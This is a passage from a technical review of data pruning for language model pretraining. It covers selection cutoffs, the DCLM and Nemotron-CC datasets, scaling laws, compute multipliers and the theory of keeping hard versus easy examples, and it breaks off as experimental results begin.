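# Data pruning for language model pretraining: a small selected subset or more of the corpus

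## The choice between selected and random text, and how to compare them

Pretraining is the first stage in building a large language model. It adjusts a neural network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the network better predicts the next token in a very large body of text. A token is a short word, part of a longer word, or a punctuation mark. Most of the text comes from web crawls, in which software follows links and saves a copy of each page. Common Crawl, a public archive of such copies, supplies most open training sets.

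Much of a web crawl is poor training material, such as menus, spam, lists of product codes and repeated copies of the same article. Developers therefore run the crawl through a filtering pipeline, a series of programs that extract the text, drop unwanted documents and remove duplicates. The last program usually scores every remaining document for quality, and the developer keeps those above a cutoff.

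A high cutoff leaves a small set of high-scoring text, while a low cutoff or none leaves a larger set that is closer to a random sample of the crawl. For the same number of training tokens, the small set usually produces the better model. But a long training run can use up the small set, and the developer must then repeat it or add text that scored lower.

### From a crawl to a training set

The DCLM pipeline shows how much text filtering removes. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, began with all Common Crawl data from before 2023 (200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens). They extracted the text from the raw pages themselves because models did worse on the ready-made text that Common Crawl provides. Rule-based filters then removed non-English pages, pages of unsuitable length and pages full of repeated lines, which left 19.9% of the documents. Removing duplicates reduced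 this to 13.7%. Finally, they trained a small classifier to distinguish ordinary web text from example answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and kept the 10% of documents it scored highest. The resulting dataset, DCLM-Baseline, contains 1.4% of the original documents and about 3.8 trillion tokens.

The kept fraction, k, is the share of the pool's tokens that survives selection, where the pool is the corpus the developer selects from. A stated k means little unless the reader knows which pool it refers to. DCLM-Baseline is roughly the top 10% of the cleaned and deduplicated text, but only 1.6% of the whole crawl, which is a selection ratio (1/k) of about 63 to 1.

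Duplicates complicate the count further. Li and colleagues estimate that DCLM-Baseline, their dataset of 3.8 trillion tokens, would shrink to about 2 trillion without exact copies of documents and to about 1 trillion without near-copies, so even a single pass over it repeats a lot of text. In *Nemotron-CC*, Su, Kong and colleagues (2024) put the unique part of FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, at 0.2 trillion of its 1.3 trillion tokens. The team, at the chip company Nvidia, built their own dataset in response to this shortage, arguing that removing about 90% of the data suits short training runs but not runs of 15 trillion tokens. Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 4.4 trillion are deduplicated web text and 1.9 trillion are synthetic, mostly a language model's rewrites of pages from the same crawl.

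### How much text a training run needs

Let D be the number of tokens that the model processes in training, repeats included. The selected set holds k × pool tokens, so the number of epochs, or full passes over it, is

epochs = D / (k × pool).

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), an Apple study of data selection, notes that the top 10% of Nemotron-CC contains only 630 billion tokens, while production models typically train on 15 trillion or more. A 15-trillion-token run on the selected text alone would go through it about 24 times.

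A similar rule gives the amount of computation, C = 6ND, where C is the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), such as additions and multiplications, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Each token requires about six operations per parameter, two to make the prediction and four to calculate how to adjust the parameters. One of the standard DCLM test runs has 6.9 billion parameters and 138 billion training tokens, which gives 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, or about 3,700 hours on one Nvidia H100 processor.

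For a fixed C, a developer can train a large model on few tokens or a small model on many. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models to find the best split. They fitted the loss, a measure of prediction error, with the formula

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the error that remains even for an ideal model, because text is not fully predictable. The second and third terms are the penalties for having a finite number of parameters and training on a finite number of tokens. Minimizing L while holding 6ND constant gives the compute-optimal N and D. The two exponents are nearly equal, so N and D should grow at about the same rate, and the best ratio between them hardly depends on the compute budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the algebra. If α and β are both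 about 0.35 and B is 2.85 times A, the optimum is 20 tokens per parameter.

That figure became the usual rule of thumb. The team tested it by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher, which was trained with the same compute.

Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that the corpus was larger than the number of training tokens, so their formula doesn't cover repeated text. The best ratio of tokens to parameters also depends on the data. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), an attempt to replicate their fit, cites later work in which the best ratio was lower for better text.

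Many developers deliberately train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a small model trained for longer than the optimum is cheaper to run afterwards. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. Such overtraining uses up selected text much sooner than compute-optimal training would.

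### Three regimes of supply

Whether a developer has to repeat documents depends on how the training budget, D, compares in size with the selected set and the whole pool. In surplus, the selected set is larger than D, so the model never sees a document twice. In shortfall, D is larger than the selected set but smaller than the pool, so the developer can either repeat selected documents or add unseen ones that scored lower. In exhaustion, D is larger than the whole pool, so even a developer who filters nothing has to repeat documents.

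The same cutoff can put different runs in different regimes. This is how the top 10% of Nemotron-CC works out:

| Training run | Training tokens | Passes over the top 10% | Passes over the whole pool | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, compute-optimal | 160 billion | 0.25 | 0.03 | Surplus |
| 70 billion parameters, compute-optimal | 1.4 trillion | 2.2 | 0.2 | Shortfall |
| Any size, long production run | 15 trillion | 24 | 2.4 | Exhaustion |

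The 15-trillion-token run would go through all of Nemotron-CC more than twice even with no selection. The same run needs only a sixteenth of the 240-trillion-token DCLM pool, but about four times the 3.8 trillion tokens in DCLM-Baseline, the subset selected from that pool.

Most published comparisons take place in surplus, where there is enough selected text to train without repeats. The DCLM benchmark tests selection methods at five scales, each with a pool about 57 times as large as the number of training tokens, so a method that keeps more than about 1.8% of the pool never has to repeat anything. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, kept enough text to avoid repeats so that they could isolate the effect of quality. That design is reasonable, but it leaves out the harm from repetition that a developer with a long run has to accept.

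Experiments on exhausting the corpus are newer. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) note that 3.8 trillion tokens is already less than the compute-optimal budget for a trillion-parameter model, which is 20 trillion by the rule of thumb. They did not have the compute to exhaust Common Crawl, so they used random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens as their pools. Some runs on the smallest pool last for 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes.

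### Conditions for a fair test

Li and colleagues complained that researchers often compared datasets using models that also differed in architecture, compute or training settings, so a better result could come from any of these rather than from the data. Their benchmark fixes the model, the number of training tokens and the pool of candidate text, so that only the selection varies.

The comparison also needs a random baseline, a model trained on the same number of tokens drawn at random from the same pool. Marion, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *When Less is More*, used random pruning to test whether selection methods are "any better than a random guess". Two of the three scores they tried did about as well as random pruning despite requiring far more compute. One was based on a model's early prediction errors and the other on how much text a model had memorized.

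When the selected text is enough to fill the training run without repetition, only one random baseline makes sense. When it is not, there are two. Comparing the selected subset with a random subset of the same size, repeated equally often, isolates the quality of the chosen documents. Comparing it with a random sample that uses as much of the pool as the run can shows what the developer gives up by selecting at all. A selection method can beat the first baseline and still lose to the second. Marion and colleagues ran both comparisons. Their smaller models trained on 33 billion tokens, which meant 4.4 passes over the full 7.6-billion-token dataset and about 44 passes over any 10% subset, random or selected.

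Studies also differ in what they call "unfiltered". In the Apple study, the unfiltered version of the DCLM pool has already had rule-based cleaning, which cuts it to 24 trillion tokens. Mohri and colleagues use the term for parsed Common Crawl with nothing removed. A gain over cleaned text comes only from the final selection, while a gain over the raw crawl also includes the benefit of dropping spam and foreign-language pages.

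Using identical training settings to compare two datasets can favour one of them. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) compared DCLM with a more strictly deduplicated version of it, using a model of 125 million parameters. DCLM did better at one learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the model's weights, but the deduplicated version did better at a slightly higher rate.

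In their explanation, a single training step lowers the error on held-out text to the extent that the training text moves the parameters in a useful direction, and this effect is proportional to the learning rate. A second effect, from the curvature of the error surface, grows with the square of the learning rate and can outweigh the first. They recommend tuning the settings separately for each dataset, as a developer would before a full run. Where that takes too much compute, they suggest ranking the datasets at a very low learning rate. Across 23 datasets, the ranking from small models trained this way correlated above 0.95 with the ranking from tuned billion-parameter models.

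Li and colleagues, however, found in their own checks that gains from better data were largely independent of the training settings. The two results are compatible if using the same settings for every dataset distorts only small differences between them. Neighbouring cutoffs, such as the top 10% and the top 15%, produce datasets that overlap heavily, so tuning could change which one performs better. Tuning also helps models make better use of repeated text, which is why Mohri and colleagues adjusted the length of training and the weight decay, a setting that limits overfitting.

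Chance is a further source of error. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets with three random seeds each, which varied only the starting parameters and the order of the data. At one billion parameters, the standard deviation in accuracy across seeds reached 2 percentage points for some datasets on most tasks, so a one-point advantage from a single pair of runs is weak evidence that one dataset is better.

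In the same experiments, ranking the datasets with models of 150 million parameters picked the winner at a billion parameters in about 80% of pairs. But a small trial on a large pool has enough selected text to avoid repetition even when the planned run will not, which makes strict cutoffs look better than they would in the planned run. The pool has to shrink along with the run, so that the trial repeats the selected text about as often as the real run would.

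For their comparison, Mohri and colleagues sampled the crawl first and then filtered the sample. The match with the full pool is imperfect, as the DCLM filters kept 2.1% of the small pool but only 1.6% of the full one. This may be because a small sample contains fewer duplicates to remove.

Finally, someone has to pay for the scores. Running a model over text costs about two operations per parameter per token, a third of the cost of training on it, but the scorer has to process the whole pool and not only the part that survives. If the run makes one pass over the selected text, scoring costs

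N_scorer / (3 × k × N)

as a share of the training compute. With k at 10%, a scoring model one tenth the size of the trained model adds a third to the bill.

Marion and colleagues got their best results with scores from a 52-billion-parameter model. By the same arithmetic, scoring their 7.6 billion tokens took about 30 times as much compute as training one of the 124-million-parameter models that used the scores. A developer can spread this compute over many training runs by reusing the scores, and simple classifiers avoid most of it. *MiniCPM4* (2025), a report on small models for personal devices, cites the compute needed by scorers built on language models as a reason to prefer fastText, a very light text classifier. BETR, the method in the Apple study, uses an embedding model to score 10 million documents, less than 0.1% of the pool, and then trains a fastText classifier on those scores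 to score the rest.

### Loss and benchmark accuracy

Training loss is the easiest metric to collect, but it cannot show which dataset is better, because it measures each model's error on its own training text, and some text is easier to predict. A model trained on near-identical product pages would have a very low training loss but perform poorly. Repeating the training data makes the comparison even less reliable, because a model that has memorized its training set predicts it well.

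The alternative is to measure every model's loss on the same held-out text. This validation loss changes smoothly as compute grows, which makes small differences visible. Mohri and colleagues average it over three collections: ordinary cleaned web text, educational pages and synthetic text. The choice of collection affects the result because a model tends to do well on text that resembles its training set.

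Compared with validation loss, benchmarks test something closer to what users want, such as correct answers to questions. But they are coarser, and small models often score no better than guessing on them. The two measures also don't always agree.

In experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues, the two measures gave conflicting results. They trained a classifier to tell a small reference set of good text from the crawl, then kept the top-scoring share of the crawl. As they tightened the cutoff, models of 350 million parameters generally answered more questions correctly on ARC-Easy, a test of school science. But for most reference sets, the loss on the reference text fell at first and then rose. With two of the sets, strict selection gave a higher loss than no selection.

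This happens because such a classifier scores a document by how likely it is in the reference set relative to the crawl, so the top documents are mainly those that look unlike ordinary web text. When the team divided a reference set into ten parts by score, stricter selection steadily lowered the loss on the highest-scoring part and sharply raised it on the lowest-scoring one. The highest-scoring part was also the closest to the benchmark. Given the same models, a developer judging by accuracy would have chosen a much smaller k than one judging by loss on the reference set.

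Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, found a similar gap for harder tasks. They ranked 18 models by loss on general web text and by accuracy on six demanding tests in mathematics, science and programming. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 means perfect agreement. The models differed in design and later training as well as in data, so this figure probably overstates the problem when comparing two datasets under the same training recipe.

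A compromise is to measure the probability a model assigns to the correct answer, which can rise long before the model starts to answer correctly. Magnusson and colleagues found that such measures correctly predicted the better dataset in over 80% of pairs on several common benchmarks, using 0.01% of the compute of the target run.

Benchmark scores can also mislead if the data was selected to match the benchmarks. BETR ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. When it targeted ten standard benchmarks, the resulting model came first on those ten but third on 39 others, behind the usual DCLM selection. A fair test therefore includes tasks that were not used to choose the data.

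### Reading a compute multiplier

A two-point difference in accuracy is hard to compare with the compute used for training. The compute multiplier expresses that difference in terms of compute. If a selected dataset has a multiplier of 2 over the random baseline, the baseline needs twice the compute to reach the same performance.

To measure the compute multiplier, a researcher trains models of several sizes on each dataset and plots performance against compute. The multiplier is the ratio of the compute needed on one dataset to the compute needed on the other to reach the same chosen performance. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* does this with 53 models per dataset, trained with between about 10¹⁹ and 10²² FLOPs. It fits the error on each benchmark's text as a function of model size and training tokens, then converts that error into accuracy and compares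 the datasets at their compute-optimal settings.

With losses the calculation is shorter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) uses it to measure how far filtering sets a model back on subjects that the developer wants it not to learn, and the same steps serve for gains. Suppose the baseline's loss follows L = a × C^(−α). A model trained on selected text with compute C_s reaches the loss L_s. The baseline would reach that loss at

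C_b = (a / L_s)^(1/α),

and the multiplier is C_b / C_s. Because α is small, minor differences in loss turn into large multipliers. If α were 0.05, a loss 2% below the baseline's would correspond to a multiplier of 1.5, and a loss 1% below it to 1.2. Errors in measuring the loss grow in the same way.

A multiplier also depends on the measure and the amount of compute. BETR's multiplier over unfiltered text averages 4.7, but on Nemotron-CC it ranges from 1.8 on WinoGrande, which tests working out what a pronoun refers to, to 10.4 on ARC-Easy. The multiplier shrinks as the two curves approach each other, and it is 1 where they cross, since the more loosely filtered dataset performs equally well there.

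Some published compute multipliers don't come from controlled comparisons. Li and colleagues report that their 7-billion-parameter model used 6.6 times less compute than Llama 3 8B and performs about as well on average over 53 tasks. The arithmetic is right, but the two models also differ in architecture, training recipe and length of training, so the ratio cannot be credited to data selection alone.

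The last limit is the supply of text. A compute-optimal run of 10²² FLOPs uses about 180 billion tokens, so even the largest runs behind the BETR curves use less than the 630 billion tokens in the top 10% of Nemotron-CC. The study's scaling analysis explicitly assumes unlimited data. Once a run has to repeat its text, the curve for the selected dataset flattens. The baseline may then reach a performance that the selected dataset cannot match with any amount of compute, in which case no finite compute multiplier can describe the difference. Mohri and colleagues therefore ignore compute and compare the lowest loss that each dataset can produce at any model size and any length of training.

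## How much selection can gain in principle

A developer can roughly estimate the gain from selection before training. This gain depends on the fraction of documents kept and on how closely the quality score tracks a document's value for training. Nobody can measure that value directly for web text, so the calculation below is only an illustration.

### An illustration with normal scores

Suppose each document has a quality score and a true value, both with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the two are jointly normal with correlation r. A document with score s then has an expected true value of r × s.

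A developer who keeps the top fraction k keeps every document above a cutoff t. The mean score of the kept documents is

i(k) = (1/k) × ∫ₜ^∞ s φ(s) ds = φ(t) / k,

where φ is the normal density. The integral comes out so simply because the derivative of φ(s) is −s φ(s). Selection therefore raises the mean value of the documents by r × i(k) standard deviations. Animal breeders use the same formula to predict the effect of breeding only from the best animals, and they call i the selection intensity.

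| Kept fraction | Cutoff t | i(k) | Gain if r = 0.3 | Gain if r = 0.6 | Pool needed to keep 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 2 trillion |
| 30% | 0.52 | 1.16 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 3.3 trillion |
| 10% | 1.28 | 1.76 | 0.53 | 1.05 | 10 trillion |
| 1% | 2.33 | 2.67 | 0.80 | 1.60 | 100 trillion |
| 0.1% | 3.09 | 3.37 | 1.01 | 2.02 | 1,000 trillion |

Selecting the top 10% of the pool instead of the whole pool adds 1.76 to i. Narrowing to the top 1% adds another 0.91, and narrowing to the top 0.1% adds another 0.70. For a training set of fixed size, each step requires a pool ten times larger. Even the 240-trillion-token DCLM pool would yield only 240 billion tokens at 0.1%, enough for a 12-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter.

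A weak score reduces the gain by the same proportion at every cutoff. Keeping the top 10% with a correlation r of 0.6 gains slightly more than keeping the top 0.1% with r at 0.3. In this example, doubling the correlation raises the gain slightly more than selecting the same amount of data from a pool a hundred times larger.

Assuming a normal distribution may overstate the benefit of strict cutoffs. If the scorer occasionally greatly overrates a document, such documents collect at the top of the ranking, and a stricter cutoff can lower the mean value of the selected data. The calculation also values each document separately, so ten near-copies of an excellent page count as ten excellent pages, although a model learns little from the last nine.

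### Hard and easy examples

Error usually falls as a power law in the number of training examples, so each further improvement takes far more data. Going from 3% to 2% error, for instance, might take ten times as many examples. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) considered how examples work together and argued that, with a good enough score for selecting them, error could fall exponentially instead, so that a few well-chosen examples would give the same improvement.

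The theory concerns the perceptron, a simple classifier that multiplies each of N input numbers by a weight, adds the results and outputs yes or no depending on the sign of the sum. A "teacher" perceptron with fixed weights labels P random inputs, and a "student" perceptron is trained on these examples to recover the teacher's weights. The student's test error is the angle between the two sets of weights divided by 180 degrees.

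To choose the examples, they briefly train another student, the probe, on the whole pool. An example's margin is its distance from the probe's decision boundary, where the answer flips from yes to no. Harder examples have smaller margins. They rank the pool by margin, keep a fraction k of it, and train a new student on that subset until it converges. In the simplest version of the theory, the probe matches the teacher exactly and the ranking contains no errors.

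Whether it is better to keep the hardest or the easiest examples depends on the number of examples per dimension, P/N. When examples are scarce, keeping the hardest ones gives a higher error than a random subset of the same size, and keeping the easiest ones works better. Easy examples show roughly which way the boundary faces, while hard ones help to fix its exact position, which is little use until the rough direction is right. When examples are plentiful, even a random subset settles the rough direction, so further easy examples are redundant and the hard ones carry most of the remaining information. The same switch appeared in ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, when it was trained on subsets of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes.

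With random data, the perceptron's error falls in proportion to 1/P. A new example is informative mainly when the student and teacher disagree on it. The share of random inputs on which they disagree is the test error, so useful examples become rarer as the student improves.

Keeping a fixed fraction of the pool, such as the hardest 10%, delays this slowdown but does not prevent it. The kept examples fill a band of fixed width around the boundary. The error at first falls exponentially as the kept set grows, but once the student's boundary lies well inside the band, most new examples are redundant again and the error returns to the same 1/P law. To stay on the exponential curve, the developer has to narrow the band by keeping a smaller fraction k each time the pool grows. The information per example then levels off at about 1.4 bits instead of falling towards zero.

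The exponential law thus applies to the number of examples kept, not to the size of the pool. In a rough calculation where the band has to be about as narrow as the target error, k shrinks in proportion to the error. Cutting the error tenfold then takes a pool at least ten times larger, as it would with random data, so this kind of selection reduces the amount of training but not the amount of data to collect.

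### What an imperfect score does

A real probe differs from the teacher by some angle θ, so the examples nearest to the probe's boundary are not the ones nearest to the true boundary. Their mean squared distance from the true boundary cannot fall below sin²θ, however strict the cutoff. Narrowing the band therefore eventually stops adding information, and the error goes back to a power law.

Sorscher and colleagues calculated the kept fraction below which stricter selection no longer helps, even with an unlimited pool of data. It is 24% for a probe with an angle of 10 degrees and 46% for one with an angle of 20 degrees. Both probes are good by ordinary standards, misclassifying only about 6% and 11% of inputs.

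For normally distributed inputs, the correlation between positions relative to the probe's boundary and the teacher's is cos θ, or 0.94 at 20 degrees. In the earlier illustration, a correlation of 0.94 would reduce the gain by only 6% at every kept fraction. Here it rules out any further gain once the kept fraction falls below 46%. The results differ because the illustration keeps documents at the top of the scale, where a small scoring error hardly matters, while keeping hard examples means taking a thin slice around zero, where the same error can be larger than the margin.

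Web text doesn't fit the assumptions behind the exponential law. In the perceptron model the input determines the correct answer, but the preceding text often doesn't determine the next token. A passage can be hard to predict because it explains something new or because it is a list of serial numbers, and a difficulty score alone doesn't separate the two cases. A classifier trained to distinguish ordinary pages from popular forum posts is probably also a much less accurate guide to which examples to keep than a probe whose weights point within 10 degrees of the correct direction.

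### The image experiments

In experiments on CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers from street photographs) and ImageNet (about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes), keeping the hardest examples from a large starting set gave lower error than the power law for random data. On SVHN, a poor score from a probe trained for only 4 epochs kept the error from falling below a power law. With a probe trained for 40 epochs, the error fell below that power law.

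The paper compared existing scores with its own on ImageNet, keeping as little as 60% of the images. The model trained on all the images reached a top-5 accuracy of 90.8%, meaning the correct class was among its five best guesses for 90.8% of the test images.

| Score used to select images | 90% kept | 80% kept | 70% kept | 60% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 89.8 | 89.9 | 89.1 | 88.2 |
| Memorization | 90.2 | 90.7 | 89.8 | 89.0 |
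| Distance from nearest prototype | 90.2 | 90.5 | 89.5 | 88.5 |
| Ensemble uncertainty | 90.4 | 90.3 | 89.3 | 89.4 |
| Maximum influence | 90.6 | 89.8 | 88.7 | 88.1 |

The memorization score is the increase in the probability of an image's correct label when that image is in the training set. The prototype score is an image's distance from the centre of the nearest cluster of similar images, and it needs no labels. Ensemble uncertainty is computed by training many networks. Influence is a training image's effect on predictions for test images.

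Training on the 80% of images selected by memorization lowered accuracy by almost nothing, while training on a random 80% lowered it by about one point. At 60%, accuracy was 1.2 points higher with the best score than with random selection, and the influence score was no better than random. Two standard deviations between otherwise identical runs was about 0.5 points, so many of the smaller differences could be chance.

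The gains are more in data than in compute. Every model trained for the same number of steps, whatever fraction of the data was kept, so a model with 60% of the images went through them about 175 times, compared with 105 times for the full set. A separate check used a constant number of epochs, so compute fell in proportion to the data. The learning curves looked similar across kept fractions, but the paper describes this evidence as preliminary.

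Much more data could be discarded in fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. An image model pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet matched or exceeded its full-dataset accuracy on CIFAR-10 when fine-tuned on only 10% of the examples. This agrees with the theory, since pretraining has already supplied the coarse information that easy examples provide.

These results are a weak guide to filtering a crawl. Keeping 80% of ImageNet is a selection ratio of 1.25 to 1, while DCLM-Baseline's is about 63 to 1. People had already removed uninformative pictures from ImageNet, and the hardest remaining ones were mostly unusual views of the right object. In an uncleaned crawl, the most unusual pages are more likely to be garbled.

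Every selection method except random selection also removed far more images from some classes than from others, which reduced accuracy. To limit this, the researchers kept at least half as many images in each class as pruning all classes evenly would have left. Web text has no such classes, so a developer who wants the same protection has to define topics or clusters first.

### Where random sampling wins

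Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, studied pruning that keeps 30% of the data or less, a range where an earlier comparison had found that random pruning beat pruning by most scores. They explain that as the pool grows, the kept set comes to resemble the original distribution restricted to the region that passes the score cutoff, so data outside that region stays missing however large the pool is.

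They call a pruning method valid if the trained model's error approaches the best its architecture can achieve as the pool grows. Random pruning is valid because a random sample has the same distribution as the pool. For two-class problems, they prove that any method whose score depends on the labels stops being valid below some kept fraction if the model is flexible enough. Another theorem, which also covers scores that ignore the labels and less flexible models, shows that under mild conditions every score has some data distribution on which it fails at small kept fractions. They prove this by constructing a distribution in which most examples score unfavourably, so a strict cutoff discards nearly all the typical ones.

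Selecting data by gradient size can fail badly, as one simulation shows. It used a million points with 20 dimensions and partly random labels, and kept the points with the largest gradients, which would change the model most. Far from the decision boundary, a point has a large gradient only if it received the unlikely label. When only 20% of the points were kept, these exceptions dominated. The region where most of the original labels were "yes" now contained mostly "no" labels, and no amount of added data corrected the trained model.

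Their remedy is to fill part of the kept subset with a random sample of the rejected examples and give those examples more weight. If the developer keeps 20% of the pool and reserves a tenth of that for random examples, each random example has to count 41 times as much as a selected one to restore the original balance. With this correction, the error approached its minimum at every kept fraction they tried. At moderate fractions, the corrected method needed a third to a half as much data as random pruning to reach the same error, but random pruning still did better when only 10% was kept.

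In tests on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, its 100-class counterpart, three well-known scores generally did worse than random pruning when less than about 30% of the data was kept. One of them, which estimates the smallest change to an image that would alter its predicted class, came close to matching random pruning when computed after a single epoch. Mixing in random examples helped, and with the best mix the methods could beat random pruning, although not always by a significant margin. The best mix was hard to find in practice.

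Ayed and Hayou's results are compatible with those of Sorscher and colleagues. On synthetic data with a linear boundary and no noise, Ayed and Hayou also saw selection beat the power law. Selection failed at small kept fractions when they made the boundary nonlinear or the labels noisy, and web text is closer to those cases.

For a web crawl, though, the guarantee for random pruning is less useful, because it applies to performance on the pool's own distribution, including the spam. Developers of language models mostly want good performance on other text and on tasks, so they filter to shift the data away from the crawl's distribution. The theorems also assume a pool that grows without limit while model size stays fixed. Even so, losing whole regions of the distribution is still a danger, because a cutoff that favours encyclopedic prose may remove nearly all dialogue, and enlarging the crawl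 will not restore it.

### Correct labels and plentiful data

Later theory extends the hard-versus-easy rule to account for label quality. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) distinguishes three rules: the true rule, the rule that labels the training data, and the rule that ranks examples for selection. The model is again linear with random inputs, and the number of examples and the number of dimensions grow together.

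When the kept fraction is fixed, data is plentiful and the ranking of examples is nearly perfect, the best choice of examples provably depends on the labels. If almost all the labels are correct, keeping the hardest examples gives the lowest error. If the labels come from a flawed rule, keeping the easiest examples is best, because a flawed rule is often wrong near the decision boundary but mostly matches the true rule far from it.

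They also compared keeping hard examples with keeping all the data in four simulated cases, which combined a small or large pool with good or poor labels. Keeping all the data was best in three cases. A small, hard subset was better only when the pool was large and the labels were good.

A test on ImageNet showed a similar switch. A trained network both labelled the images and selected among them. Keeping easy examples worked better when that network had learned from 160,000 images, and keeping hard ones worked better when it had learned from 1.2 million. But the larger set provided both more data and a better labeller, so the test cannot show which caused the switch.

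Dohmatob and colleagues use the same theory to explain mixed results from fine-tuning language models on mathematics. In published results, one 32-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% on a competition exam after training on 1,000 examples chosen from 59,000, and 53.3% after training on all 59,000. On the hardest questions, however, the score rose from 28.4% with 1,000 examples to 64.9% with a million. They argue that the results differ because the model was already strong on most questions but weak on the hardest ones. This explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and the training sets came from different projects. A model at the start of pretraining also lacks the skills that the small sets refined.

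In *Hard Way, The Only Way*, Dohmatob (2026) works out how small the best subset can be. When there are many more examples (P) than dimensions (N), the labels are correct and the ranking is perfect, a linear classifier does best with about 2N examples. These lie in two thin bands close to the decision boundary but not on it. The classifier's error is then about 0.23 × N/P, whereas training on all P examples gives an error proportional to √(N/P).

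With 40 dimensions and 40,000 examples, for instance, the best subset has 80 examples, or 0.2% of the pool. The formulas give an error of about 0.02% for the subset and 0.76% for the full set. But much of this gain arises because the training method fits yes-or-no labels by least squares, which uses easy examples poorly. The perceptron of Sorscher and colleagues reaches an error proportional to N/P without selection.

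The gain is much smaller when there are far fewer examples than dimensions. With a perfect ranking, it is then best to keep the easiest 54%, which by the same formulas helps about as much as having 27% more data. If the ranking is poor, it is best to keep everything.

The result also depends on what the model predicts. Dohmatob finds that when the target is a number instead of a class, the labels are right on average, and data is plentiful, using all of the data is best, even with a perfect ranking. A classifier only has to put its boundary in the right place, so examples near the boundary can be enough. A language model has to learn a probability for every possible next token, which is more demanding than choosing the right side of a boundary. Selection may therefore help less in pretraining than it does in two-class problems.

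Noisy labels reverse the usual preference for hard examples. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) includes an experiment in which some labels are wrong. A first model trains on the whole set, and a second trains only on the examples that the first classified correctly. The second model is more accurate because many of the discarded examples had wrong labels. A score based on prediction error would rank the discarded examples as hardest and keep them.

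In pretraining, the "label" is the next token, so garbled or false text amounts to wrong labels. The theory therefore supports removing such text first and looking for difficult text only in what remains. The usual web-text classifiers help only with the first step, because they measure how closely text resembles good writing, not how difficult it is. A developer also can't find the best subset by substituting a language model's parameter count for N, because the 2N result depends on independent random inputs and a single linear boundary, and tokens in a document are far from independent.

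In these theories, a model can also train on the kept examples until it converges, with no penalty for repetition. A language model usually makes one or a few passes over its training set, and further passes gradually become less useful. A subset that is ideal for a perceptron trained to convergence could run out long before a language model finishes training.

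## What experiments show as the kept fraction shrinks

Most quality scores for web text rank documents by how closely they resemble a reference set of good text, whereas the perceptron theory ranks examples by difficulty. Several experiments with such scores keep enough text for the model to read each document only once, which isolates the effect of selection.

### How a quality classifier ranks documents

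Nait Saada and colleagues studied classifier filtering in which an embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers representing its content. A simple classifier then trains on equal numbers of documents from the reference set and the crawl. It scores each new document by estimating the probability that the document came from the reference set.

If the classifier is as accurate as it can be, the score is

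s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_crawl(x)),

where p_ref(x) and p_crawl(x) are the probabilities of drawing x from the reference set and from the crawl. Dividing the top and bottom by p_crawl(x) gives s = r / (r + 1), where r(x) = p_ref(x) / p_crawl(x) is the likelihood ratio. The score rises with r, so the classifier ranks documents by likelihood ratio.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are only three kinds of text:

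| Kind of text | Share of reference set | Share of crawl | Likelihood ratio r | Score s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to questions | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.97 |
| Explanatory prose | 60% | 20% | 3 | 0.75 |
| Everything else | 10% | 79% | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Explanatory prose makes up most of the reference set, but it ranks below answers because it is also common in the crawl. A developer who keeps the top 21% of the crawl gets all the answers and prose, in the crawl's ratio of 1 to 20, while one who keeps only the top 1% gets answers and no prose.

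In general, the kept text has the distribution

p_kept(x) = w(x) × p_ref(x),

where w(x) is proportional to 1/r(x) above the cutoff and is zero below it. A selection that copied the reference set would have the same w for every document. Classifier filtering leaves out everything below the cutoff and over-represents documents just above it.

Real classifiers also respond to cruder signals. Shum, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Data Selection*, calculated which words most affect the DCLM classifier's score. "Why", "Answer:" and "Question:" were among the words that raised the score most, while "Posted" and "Comments" lowered it. The sites that contributed most to the classifier's selection included forums for physics and mathematics questions.

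Nait Saada and colleagues found a similar problem with document length. One of their reference sets was OpenOrca, a collection of answers to instructions, whose documents are shorter than typical web pages. The classifier learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality. This bias disappeared only when the crawl documents in the classifier's training data were about as short as the reference documents.

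### Accuracy and loss under stricter cutoffs

For their main experiments, Nait Saada and colleagues selected text from RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, and trained 350-million-parameter models on about 8 billion tokens each. Even the top 1% of the corpus contains about 320 billion tokens, 40 times as many as each model was trained on.

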